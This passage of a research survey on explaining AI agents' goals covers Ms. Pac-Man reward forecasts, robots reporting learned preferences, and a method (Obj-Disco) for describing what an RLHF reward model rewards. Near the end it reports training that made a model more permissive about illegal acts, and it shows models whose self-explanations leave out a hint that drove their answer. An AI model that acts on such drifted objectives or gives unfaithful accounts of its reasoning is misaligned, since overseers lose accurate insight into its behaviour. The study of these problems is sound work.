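E[R₀] is the reward the agent expects from its next step, E[R₁] the reward from the step after that, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for less. In the researchers' example, a drone can fly up and reach a treasure worth 4 points on its fifth step, or fly down and collect a 1-point coin on each of steps two to five. With γ at 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are similar, but the forecast shows that one path leads to a single large reward and the other to several small ones.

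The agent's network outputs the forecast as one number for each of the next 40 steps and one more for everything later. It learns the first number from the reward it receives, and the others from the forecast it makes one step later. Participants saw a bar chart of the forecast and a one-sentence summary by the language model GPT-4o.

The simplest explanation was a sentence naming the agent's next action.

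The last was a saliency map. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed this type of map to show only what matters for the action the agent chose. Their program blurs or removes one part of the scene, recalculates the action values and converts them into probabilities with the usual exponential rule. It then measures Δp, the fall in the probability of the chosen action, and D, how much the other actions' probabilities change relative to one another. The importance of that part of the scene is

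importance = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

Suppose blurring a ghost lowers the probability of turning left from 0.8 to 0.3 and doesn't affect how the other actions compare with one another. Then Δp is 0.5, K is 1, and the ghost's importance is 0.67. If blurring also changed how the other actions compare, with D equal to 1, the ghost's importance would fall to 0.5.

These maps had worked well in chess. Forty experienced players solved 72% of puzzles with them and 57% without any map, but only 41% and 25% with two older types of saliency map. But chess players already know that the goal is checkmate, so a map that highlights the relevant pieces gives them a hint about how to achieve it, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man participants had to work out the goal itself.

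### Which goals people recognized

The table gives the overall accuracy for each explanation, then the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100.

| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
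| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. Even then, when the agent was trying to eat dots, slightly more people chose pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41). The maze corridors are full of dots, so an agent heading for a pill eats many of them anyway, and a short clip may not show which one is its goal.

Most of the reward forecast's advantage came from one goal, losing a life. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the minus signs alone. They chose it 51 times when it was correct, and only 24 times in about 300 answers when it wasn't. For the other three goals combined, they were right about 30% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

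A more expert reader could have told those three goals apart. The forecasts showed a reward every two or three steps for the agent that ate dots, one every 20 to 30 steps for the agent that hunted ghosts, and half a point at every step for the agent that tried to survive. Over 40 steps, eating a dot every two and a half steps would earn 16 points and surviving would earn 20, so the pattern is a much better clue than the total. But when people saw the surviving agent's forecast, they chose dots more often (42) than survival (27). *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that describes the study in more detail, suggests that most participants lacked the technical knowledge to interpret the pattern. Experience with AI didn't seem to help, though. Across all four explanations, people with some experience were right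 33% of the time, and people with none were right 36% of the time.

People who saw the sentence naming the next action tended to choose survival whatever the agent's goal was, which may be why the sentence seemed to work for the agent that was trying to survive. They chose survival in 46 of about 100 answers when it was correct, and in 98 of about 300 when it wasn't. The sentence also contained very little information. In nine of the 20 scenes, agents with different goals had the same best action, so their explanations would have been identical.

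With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 answers were that it wanted to eat dots and only 16 were correct. Towers and colleagues think the maps misled people because the network relied on different parts of the scene from the ones participants considered important for a goal. A map also doesn't show why something matters. If it highlights a ghost, the agent could be fleeing from the ghost, hunting it or trying to run into it.

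The evidence that the maps misled people is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help. The overall accuracy of 22.5% is not significantly below 25%, and for the agent that ate dots, the most popular wrong answer led the correct one by only 30 to 27. The comparison also favoured the video and the forecast, because Towers had developed both to explain an agent's future, while the other two methods were meant to explain only its next action.

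### A single moment and four options

People judged each agent from one moment, although an agent's goal shows in how it plays over a whole game. People would probably recognize the goal of an agent that repeatedly ran into ghosts after watching it for a few minutes. Some participants found even the video too short. The study had no group that only watched the agents play, so it can't show whether finding a similar past moment works better than showing a longer stretch of ordinary play.

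The list of options made the task easier, because someone who would never imagine that an agent wants to lose a life can still recognize this goal when they see it. Developers investigating a faulty agent have no such list, and may be looking for a mistake that nobody has thought of. The four goals were also much simpler than most real objectives. Each agent earned rewards for only one or two kinds of event, with no trade-off like the one between time and bumps, so a participant could score 100% without estimating a feature weight.

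All the results come from one video game. Towers points out that people may treat a game more playfully than a decision in healthcare or driving, where they might examine the explanation more carefully. The survey had no attention checks after its introductory questions, and the average time per answer fell from over 30 seconds to about 15 by the end. The agents also occasionally made moves that didn't suit their goals, which could have confused even careful participants.

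### Confident answers were often wrong

Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The next table groups the two lowest ratings together and the two highest together, because few people chose the extremes. The number of answers is in brackets.

| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
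| Reward forecast | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right only with the video. For the other three explanations combined, people were right 28% of the time when they felt unsure and 29% when they felt confident.

Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose for the sentence naming the next action, but this pattern depends on the lowest and highest ratings. People got five of nine answers right when they felt very unconfident, and ten of 48 when they felt very confident. Across the three middle ratings, accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 29.7%. A safer conclusion than "confident people did worse" is that confidence did not predict accuracy.

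People were confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the next action, but those 220 answers were right hardly more often than guesses. That is overconfidence on any reasonable interpretation of "confident", even if someone used the word for an answer they thought was only 60% likely to be right.

After answering four questions with each explanation, participants rated how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it. Neither rating correlated with accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the next-action sentence 3.50 for understanding and the video 3.56, although they identified the goal correctly nearly twice as often with the video. They rated the reward forecast lowest for both ease and understanding, although their accuracy with it was second highest.

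A short sentence such as "move left" is easy to understand, which may be why people rated it so highly. Working out which goal would lead to that move was difficult. People took longer to give correct answers about the next action than wrong ones (p = .029), perhaps because some stopped to imagine how the move would serve each goal. However, the other three of the four such comparisons showed no difference.

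### Explanations that help without satisfying people

In an earlier Pac-Man study, people's satisfaction was an equally poor guide to their understanding. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents with different priorities: eating blue ghosts, eating power pills and staying alive. Some participants saw only scenes from the game and the agent's action in each. Others could also move a slider that gradually changed each scene into one where the agent would act differently. For instance, if removing a ghost made the agent take a shortcut, participants could infer that the agent had been avoiding it.

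Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Those who saw only the original scenes identified the strategies of 0.8 out of three agents on average, compared with 1.65 for those who saw the researchers' altered scenes (p = .001). Those who saw scenes altered by an older method averaged 1.18.

The altered scenes did not make people more satisfied, although the researchers had expected this as well. Their one-sided test gave a p-value of .996, which suggests that people who saw the altered scenes were less satisfied than those who saw no explanation. Some complained about visual glitches, and the altered scenes may also have taken more effort to interpret. Nor did the scenes help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer, a choice that also requires knowing which strategies work well in Pac-Man.

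Conversely, an explanation can satisfy people without teaching them anything. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. People gave both kinds equally high satisfaction ratings, but those who received the useful explanations had significantly better mental models.

Researchers still rely on ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, reports that explanations from a language model significantly raised people's perceived understanding of an AI system's decisions and their perceived trust in it. Those results don't show whether people understood the decisions better.

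### Five weeks with a patrol robot

People in these experiments spent only minutes with an agent, so they had little chance to notice their mistakes. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked alongside a robot for up to five weeks. The robot patrolled a rehabilitation unit, mainly for elderly patients, and sent an alert to the staff's phones if it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. For some alerts, staff could press a button for further explanation.

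The researchers questioned staff before and after an introductory tutorial, and then every week. The questions covered how the robot worked, not what its objective was. For example, the researchers asked what the robot does after finding a closed door and how it recognizes that a person is standing. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would give a score of about 0.2 out of 1. Staff also rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

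Nineteen people answered the questions both before and after the tutorial.

| Topic | Score before | Score after | Certainty before | Certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Not covered | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial made people much surer about both kinds of topic, and the rise in certainty was significant even for topics it left out. Their scores improved significantly only on the topics it covered. Scores and certainty ratings measure different things, so 0.41 and 0.30 aren't directly comparable.

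The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared 67 later staff questionnaires with the time each person had spent logged in to the robot's app. On topics that people had had a chance to learn about, certainty rose with use (a correlation of .62), but scores showed no significant trend (.10). On the other topics, heavier users also tended to be more certain (.30), but they scored lower (−.40).

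Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot worked in ways people didn't expect and that nothing corrected their guesses. For instance, the robot inferred that a door was closed when it could find no path into the room. A nurse who thought the robot recognized the door itself would presumably be puzzled if a trolley blocking an open doorway set off an alert. Staff often said they were guessing, even when they were moderately sure of an answer.

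The fall in scores should be interpreted with some caution. Many people filled in several of the 67 questionnaires, so the results are less certain than the p-values imply. By this stage, the topics people couldn't have learned about were mainly how the robot detected closed doors and standing patients. Anyone who had asked for an explanation of one of these was no longer in the group that couldn't have learned about it, which left the heavy users who had never asked. They may have differed from other staff in more than their hours of use. The researchers found no significant difference in scores or certainty between people in their first week with the robot and people who had worked alongside it for at least a month.

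Gebellí and colleagues recommend that robots give people feedback to keep their sense of understanding close to what they actually know. They also warn that people who suddenly discover how little they understood may become frustrated, lose trust in the robot and stop using it.

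## Robots that report what they have learned about a person's preferences

While a robot is still learning what its owner wants, it can explain only its current estimate. It acts on that estimate, and each lesson can change it. An owner who misjudges the estimate may repeat lessons the robot has already learned or stop teaching too early. A demonstration of an update can help the owner decide whether to keep it, but the owner also has to decide what to teach next.

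### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

Many robots learn preferences by showing a person two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. The robot usually asks the question it expects to learn the most from. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that such questions can mislead the person answering them. In their example, a robot arm that puts away dishes has learned that it should stack them but not how high to carry them.

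| Kind of question | First option | Second option | What the robot learns | What the person concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Stays low and stacks the dishes | Stays high and doesn't stack them | The preferred height | The robot is unsure about height and stacking |
| Revealing | Starts low, rises, stacks the dishes | Starts high, descends, stacks the dishes | Nothing, because the average height is the same | The robot is unsure only about height |
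| Balanced | Stays low and stacks the dishes | Starts high, then comes down to stack them | The preferred height | The robot is unsure only about height |

To find balanced questions, the robot needs a model of how people interpret them. Habibian and colleagues assume that people look at how the options differ. If both options stack the dishes, people infer that the robot has learned to stack, and if the heights differ, they infer that it is unsure about height. The model also assumes that people remember only the last few questions. The robot then chooses the question Q with the highest value of

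I(θ\*; answer) + λ · b(z\*)

The first term is the information the robot expects to gain from the answer about the person's true weights, θ\*. In the second term, z\* describes what the robot has learned so far and how sure it is, and b(z\*) is the probability the person would assign to this description after seeing Q. The number λ sets how much revealing counts relative to learning. As the robot learns, each answer adds less information and the first term shrinks towards zero, so the robot gradually comes to choose questions only to reveal what it has learned.

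In simulations, when questions were chosen only to be informative, people learned no more about the robot's progress than they did from random questions. The robot learned about as slowly from questions chosen only to be revealing as it did from random ones. The balanced questions did well on both measures, but the simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the model assumes.

The researchers had already tested this model on 50 people online. Each person saw sets of three questions from a robot arm that was learning preferences about its height, its distance from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. They then rated how well the robot understood each preference, and gave significantly lower ratings to those it was unsure about (p < .001). These were ideal conditions, because the robot made every question as revealing as it could.

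Ten other people taught a real robot arm, once by answering informative questions and once by answering balanced ones. Their ratings of how well its final behaviour matched their wishes did not differ significantly, but they found the balanced questions easier to answer and more revealing. The analysis seems to have treated repeated ratings from the same ten people as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

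A further study, also with ten people, tested more directly whether people understood what the robot had learned. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but let it learn where to put the cup. People were undecided about whether it had learned anything after twelve informative questions, but after twelve balanced questions they correctly said that it had learned which shelf to use and where on the shelf to put the cup, but not which cup to pick up.

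In a stacking task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. When the robot asked informative questions, people answered all twelve and never felt confident enough to stop. When it asked balanced questions, they stopped after about six. That was a few more than necessary, but they had a much better idea of when the robot had learned enough.

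### Modelling what the teacher thinks the robot knows

This method works only when the robot chooses the questions. If the person chooses the lessons, the robot needs another way to report its progress. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed that a robot should model what its teacher thinks the robot knows, and respond when the teacher seems to be wrong. *Second-order theory of mind* is psychologists' term for reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs.

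*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested the idea with a card game. A person teaches a simulated learner a rule, for example that red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2 and green cards can go in either. The cards also differ in shape, number and fill. Someone who puts three red diamonds in bin 1 may think they have taught the learner where red cards go, but the learner can't yet rule out that bin 1 is for diamonds.

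People tend to make this mistake because they focus on examples that fit the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives. When a person's cards suggest that they have misjudged the learner, the learner adds an *understanding statement* to its usual report of uncertainty. For example, it might tell the person that they seem to want it to know the rule is about colour, but that the rule could still be about shape.

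The analysis covered 30 people, who each taught this learner and two others that didn't model their beliefs. The other learners also sometimes gave two statements, so that the first wouldn't have an advantage just by giving more feedback. The amount of information in people's cards differed significantly between the learners (p < .002) and was greatest for the one that modelled their beliefs. Callaghan and colleagues had also expected that learner to make teaching more efficient, but the benefits they highlight are the more informative cards and feedback that people found more useful.

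### When several people teach the same robot

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, for a conference in May 2027) adapts understanding statements to robots that learn feature weights. ("ToM-2" stands for second-order theory of mind.) In the paper's example, several members of a family teach a robot to set the table. One person shows it where the cutlery goes on Monday, and another shows it where the mug goes on Thursday. The first person then returns and teaches it about the mug again, unaware that it has already learned this. The researchers call the gap between what the robot has learned and what a teacher thinks it has learned *teacher-model drift*.

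Each lesson is a pair of table arrangements, with one marked as better. The pair rules out all the weights under which the other arrangement would score higher. The robot makes its understanding statements in the same form, by showing two arrangements and marking the one it has learned to prefer. It can choose this pair in two ways:

- **A summary** shows the average of what the robot currently believes. It is the same whoever the teacher is.
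- **A correction** depends on the teacher. From all the statements that agree with what the robot has learned, it picks the one that removes the most from the teacher's outdated picture.

Choosing a correction is a form of machine teaching, like choosing the delivery robot's demonstrations. Here, though, the person is learning how much the robot has learned so far, rather than a fixed reward function.

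### A worked example in bits

Suppose the robot only has to learn in which direction from the plate a cup belongs. It already knows that the cup goes on the right-hand side, so the direction could be anything from 0° (behind the plate) through 90° (to the right) to 180° (in front).

If the robot chose a question, its best choice would be whether the cup should go behind the plate or in front of it. Either answer would rule out half of the directions. The value of a lesson or an answer in bits is

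bits = −log₂(share of the directions that remain)

so this answer is worth 1 bit. With two options, a question that the robot chooses can never be worth more than 1 bit on average, because the robot doesn't know what the answer will be. A teacher does know the answer. One who wants the cup behind the plate and slightly to the right can show that behind is better than right. Only the directions from 0° to 45° are then possible. That is a quarter of the original range, so the lesson is worth 2 bits.

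A second teacher who missed this lesson still thinks the robot considers all 180° possible, so their picture of what the robot knows is 2 bits out of date. The robot can now send them a statement.

| Statement to the second teacher | Directions left in the teacher's picture | Drift removed | Drift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° to 180° | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Summary: the cup belongs at about 22.5° | 0° to 112.5° | 0.68 bits | 1.32 bits |
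| Correction: behind is better than right | 0° to 45° | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The summary removes so little because, as a constraint, it rules out only the directions more than 90° away from 22.5°, and the teacher had already ruled out most of those. The correction removes exactly the part of the teacher's picture that is out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni give the same amounts, 2 bits and 0.68 bits, for an abstract version of this example.

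If the robot didn't say what it had learned, the second teacher might well show it again that behind is better than right. This would update the teacher's beliefs about what the robot knows, but it would teach the robot nothing new.

The calculation is exact only if every lesson rules directions out completely, but the learner in the experiments only treated them as less plausible. The robot also can't observe what a teacher believes about it, so it estimates this by assuming that the teacher remembers every lesson they gave and every statement they received, and draws the same conclusions from them as the robot would.

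In simulations, four teachers took turns giving two lessons at a time. The number of lessons needed for a fairly accurate estimate grew in proportion to the number of weights. With 20 weights, the robot needed about 32 rounds when it chose its own questions. It needed about 16 with teachers who always knew what the robot had learned, but 22 with teachers who knew only about their own lessons. Corrections reduced the 22 rounds to about 19. Summaries helped with ten weights, but not with 20 or more.

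### Teaching alongside a hidden co-teacher

The researchers then recruited people online and analysed data from 101 of them. The participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, and a picture showed them the correct arrangement. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher, two lessons at a time, until each had given eight. A screen hid the co-teacher's lessons. Every participant taught the robot once without statements, once with summaries and once with corrections. They had to put each statement into their own words before they could continue.

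The study used two main measures. *Alignment* compares all the sets of weights the robot still considers possible with the true weights. It would be 1 if the robot were certain and correct. *Regret*, as in the closed-loop lessons about the delivery robot, is the reward lost by acting on mistaken weights. The table gives the effect sizes for corrections.

| Measure | Corrections compared with no statements | Corrections compared with summaries |
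|---|---|---|
| Robot's final alignment | 0.30 (p = .006) | 0.24 (p = .018) |
| Regret removed by participants' own lessons | 0.24 (p = .038) | 0.07 (p = .476) |

These effects are all small. Each effect size is the average difference between two conditions divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of people did better with corrections, and an effect of 0.07 means that about 53% did.

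Final alignment depends partly on the co-teacher, which gave half of the lessons and always had exact information about what the robot had learned. The regret removed by participants' own lessons therefore better shows how the statements affected their teaching. On this measure, corrections were better than no statements but hardly better than summaries. However, the two measures aren't directly comparable, so part of the difference between their results may have nothing to do with who was teaching.

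People may also learn more from a summary than the mathematics accounts for. Someone who sees a cup behind the plate and slightly to the right will probably conclude that the robot has learned roughly that position, not just that the cup belongs within 90° of it. The program also built both kinds of statement by slightly altering the arrangement that matched the robot's average belief, so either kind showed participants roughly where the robot would put things.

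Alignment and regret both measure what the robot learned, so they are only indirect evidence of the teacher's mental model. A person could understand the robot perfectly and still choose an uninformative pair of arrangements, or ignore its statements and choose a useful pair by luck. After each turn, participants also rated how much the robot had learned about each object. Those ratings could have shown directly whether corrections gave people a more accurate picture of what the robot knew, but Mirenzi and Admoni do not report them.

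### Naming the feature that is still unclear

A robot can also tell its teacher what it has *not* learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person guides a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. Suppose in three demonstrations the mug tilts by 2, 3 and 2 degrees, but passes 10, 35 and 60 cm from a laptop. The consistently small tilt suggests the person cares about keeping the mug upright. The varying distance could mean that they don't care how close the mug gets to the laptop, or that they were too busy with the mug to think about the laptop.

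The program looks for features that vary in this way by comparing each feature's variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations, some of which take the feature into account and some of which don't. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

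Twelve people each taught a real robot arm under the same three conditions: an explanation that named the feature, an example of the robot's behaviour, and no guidance. The feature was either the distance to the laptop or the distance to a person, and participants gave three demonstrations for each. The researchers reminded them every time that the robot should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and people.

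After the new demonstrations, the researchers measured the quality of the paths that the robot's updated reward function ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available paths, naming the feature improved quality by 0.021. Quality fell slightly when people had no guidance (by 0.018) and when they had watched the robot (by 0.016). The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < .001).

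Much of this advantage came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. If it had named the laptop, it treated them mainly as evidence about the laptop. In the other two conditions, it treated them as evidence about every feature, because it had no information about what the person had concentrated on. When the researchers removed this narrower interpretation, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have improved the robot's interpretation of the demonstrations at least as much as the person's understanding of the robot.

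Neither demonstration time nor workload differed significantly between the conditions, probably because people had to guide the same arm across the same table each time. Five people liked the explanation best, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

The explanation did change how people taught. When the robot named the distance to a person, the standard deviation of participants' average distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as without guidance. The mug's height and tilt also varied more. People seem to have paid less attention to whatever the robot hadn't named, as the instructions encouraged them to. A robot that weighted every demonstration equally for every feature could wrongly conclude that the laptop no longer mattered.

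People also interpreted the explanation differently. When the robot said that it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the mug as far away as possible, while others brought it closer to show what distance was safe enough. The robot didn't tell them what it currently believed about the laptop.

### Explaining the question

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks the person to choose between paths instead of giving more demonstrations. It shows two simulated paths, names the feature it is uncertain about, and asks the person to focus on that feature when choosing. It also discards its existing estimate of the feature's weight, which it learned from demonstrations in which the person neglected the feature. Otherwise, it could waste its early questions correcting a misleading estimate.

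Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two features, with and without each of these changes. Naming the feature and discarding the old estimate each significantly improved the reward function the robot learned, and doing both helped most.

Naming the feature also lowered workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. People found the questions easier to answer and felt they better understood what each one was for (p = .026). Their rating of their own understanding is weak evidence of a better mental model, because the robot had just told them what the questions were for.

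When participants ranked the versions, they did not significantly favour the ones with explanations. One person wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked to balance all the features themselves. In simulations where only one feature was unclear, explanations helped at first, but the robot's choices became worse if it kept asking people to consider that feature alone, because their answers contained no information about how to weigh it against the others.

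In both of these studies with people, the researchers made sure that the robot named the right feature. A robot that identified the gap itself would sometimes name the wrong feature, which might draw people's attention away from what it needed to learn.

### Teachers who are wrong about the world

A teacher who knows exactly what a robot has learned can still mislead it by acting on a false belief. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wrongly believes that a footbridge is slippery and keeps redirecting the robot to a route that takes six minutes longer. At 2 points per minute, the detour loses 12 points. If the robot assumes that the owner knows the bridge is safe, it can explain the corrections only by concluding that the owner dislikes bridges enough to give up 12 points to avoid one. It may then avoid other bridges that the owner would be happy for it to use.

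Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs about an environment change people's feedback in this way. They asked 211 people to help plan routes for an elf who had to fetch a cookie without falling into any holes. Everyone had the same goal. The researchers told some people, chosen at random, that the ground was stable, and the others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw the elf move, so they couldn't find out which was true.

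They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route into a different shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to find another way. People who had read that the ground was slippery rated a slip as more likely, and their feedback favoured routes that stayed away from the holes. The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so a robot probably couldn't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

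The researchers also used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the instructions' effect on feedback came through people's beliefs about slipping. On maps that looked like dry grass, the instructions shifted feedback by about 0.59 standard deviations through these beliefs and by 0.48 in other ways. On maps that looked icy, the figures were 0.33 and 0.66.

Some of the remaining effect could have come from people doing what they thought the instructions implied. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route. They could randomly assign instructions but not beliefs, so the evidence that the instructions changed people's feedback is stronger than the evidence about how they changed it. The instructions were very blunt. Misconceptions about a real robot's surroundings are likely to be subtler and may have smaller effects.

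An owner who watched the robot cross the footbridge safely might stop worrying about it. But an owner who always sends the robot another way will never see it cross, a point Shaheen and colleagues make about cautious users in general. An understanding statement might not help either, because if the robot reported that it had learned to avoid the bridge, the owner would think it had learned the right lesson. To reveal the mistake, the robot would also have to say that it considered the bridge safe.

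## Describing what a language model has been trained to want

When designers give a robot a list of features, it can report that it is unsure about one of them, such as the distance to a laptop. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such list. Almost anything about an answer could affect the reward it receives, from its length to whether it flatters the reader.

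Developers usually train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a neural network, called the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model takes the place of a handwritten reward function, and the developers train the language model to write answers that it scores highly. Before they can explain to people what the reward model rewards, the developers must find that out themselves, whereas Huang and colleagues already knew their car's five weights.

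Unlike the simulated car, a language model can also describe its own objective in fluent sentences. The description may be wrong even if it is easy to understand.

### Turning a reward score into a list of objectives

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a program called Obj-Disco. It approximates a reward model's scores with a short list of objectives in plain English, each with a weight:

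reward ≈ w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

This looks like the delivery robot's reward function, but each r is now a score between 0 and 1. Another language model gives the score by rating an answer on a quality such as length or clarity. The developers decide how many objectives to look for.

The program needs *checkpoints*, which are copies of the language model saved at intervals during training. It then repeats these steps:

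1. Take a random sample of prompts and keep those where the current list explains the rewards worst, averaged over all the checkpoints.
2. Show another language model how the answers to these prompts changed during training, along with the objectives already on the list, and ask it to describe the main trend.
3. From the suggestions, select the objective that would reduce the remaining error most.
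4. Check that several other language models, given only the objective's description, score the answers in roughly the same way.
5. Check that the average score for the objective follows a predictable curve during training, such as a steady rise or one that levels off.
6. Add the objective to the list if it passes both checks.

If the list contains only "longer answers", the program compares the actual rewards for some prompts with the rewards it predicts from length.

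| Prompt | Actual reward | Predicted from length | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to mend a flat tyre | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A poem about autumn | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| How to get into a locked car | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The program would focus on the prompt about the locked car. If training had changed the answers to that prompt from refusals to instructions, the other language model might suggest that the reward model gives higher scores to permissive answers.

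The two checks keep the list readable, but they can leave out relevant behaviours and objectives. A behaviour that became more common early in training and then rarer could fail the check for a predictable curve, however much it affected the reward. The program would also reject an objective that no short description captures. The checks use language models in place of human readers, so an objective could pass even if people would interpret its description differently.

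### Choosing examples of an objective

A description such as "more helpful" can mean many things, so the program illustrates each objective with a small set of examples, perhaps five. An example consists of one prompt and the answers that successive checkpoints gave to it. The program looks for the set with the highest value of

(1 − λ) · (sum of the examples' fidelity) + λ · (√n₁ + √n₂ + …)

An example's *fidelity* is exp(−Σ(u_t − f_t)²), where u_t is its score for the objective at checkpoint t and f_t is the value of the overall trend there. An example that follows the trend exactly has a fidelity of 1. The program also sorts the prompts into topics, such as coding or creative writing, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of examples from each topic. Because of the square roots, each further example from the same topic adds less, which favors variety. λ sets how much variety counts.

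Suppose λ is 0.5 and the set already contains two coding examples. Another coding example with a fidelity of 0.9 would add 0.61, while a creative-writing example with a fidelity of 0.6 would add 0.80, so the program would choose the creative-writing example. The program picks examples greedily, like the one that selected traffic situations for the car.

Unlike the car's program, it has no model of what a viewer might wrongly believe. If answers became both longer and more detailed, an example that perfectly fit the trend towards more detail could illustrate the trend towards greater length just as well. A program that teaches by ruling out alternatives would look for a prompt where the answers became more detailed but not longer.

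### Could people recognize the objectives?

Chen and colleagues tested the examples with a goal identification task. Participants saw a set of examples, chosen either by the program or at random, and picked which of four objectives the set illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time with the program's examples and 25.5% with the random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Only the result for the program's examples was significantly better than chance (p < .001, versus p = .462 for the random ones).

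The published figures are consistent with about 200 judgments for each kind of example. With that many, the 14-percentage-point gap between the two kinds would also be significant. But the test treated every judgment as independent, so if the same people made many of them, the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

People still chose the wrong objective three times out of five. Assuming they either recognized the objective or guessed at random, they recognized it in about 20% of trials. A developer who uses the program has an easier task, because the description appears beside the examples. But the experiment doesn't show whether someone who reads the description and examples can predict how the language model will answer a new prompt, or knows how it trades off one objective against another.

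### Is the list accurate?

To check the list itself, the researchers trained a new copy of the language model using the list as the reward. They then scored the new copy's answers with the original reward model. In every setting they tried, the new copy scored more than 90% as high as the originally trained model. Some settings used a reward that the researchers had built from three known objectives, and others used reward models that anyone can download.

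The measure overstates the list's effect because it includes what the language model earned before training. If an untrained model earned 0.8 points per answer, the originally trained one 1.0 and the new copy 0.9, the share would be 90%, even though the list produced only half of the improvement. A high share also doesn't prove that the list names the right objectives, because a model trained to write longer answers may earn most of the reward for detail.

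People also compared the results. They read an answer from the originally trained model and picked the most similar of four others.

| Source of the answer | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Obj-Disco's list | 35.6% |
| Model trained on a list that a language model proposed in one go | 27.1% |
| Model before this training | 20.6% |
| Model trained on a list produced by repeated filtering | 16.7% |

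Obj-Disco's model did significantly better than each of the others, but its margin over the simplest alternative was modest, and people chose one of the other three answers almost two-thirds of the time.

Obj-Disco may be most useful for finding objectives that nobody intended. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, then ran Obj-Disco on the result 34 times. In 58.8% of the runs, it listed an objective that a language-model judge classified as misaligned, such as greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. Two other methods did this less often: a single request never listed such an objective, and repeated filtering did in 20.6% of runs. Using a hand-written list of 15 possible objectives found one in 44.1% of runs. With so few runs, that isn't clearly worse than Obj-Disco, but someone has to think of the objectives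 beforehand.

A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore have a 41% chance of missing the problem. Three independent runs would reduce that to about 7%. The developer would also have to notice the objective in the list, where its weight could look negligible. In one run, permissiveness had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.27 for length and 0.35 for specific, clear advice. Yet changing an answer from fully refusing to fully permissive would add as many points as raising its length score by 0.3.

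Even an accurate list of what training rewarded may not match how the trained model behaves. Standard training penalizes a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so earlier habits can survive. Models trained on the same reward can also differ in how well they learned to earn it, as the two cars did in the study of critical states.

### Asking the model

Language models can answer questions about themselves, so a user might ask one why it gave an answer. Researchers check such explanations by changing the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that the answer is B, and the model answers B but attributes its choice to the evidence. If it answers C when the hint is removed, the hint caused the first answer and the explanation left it out.

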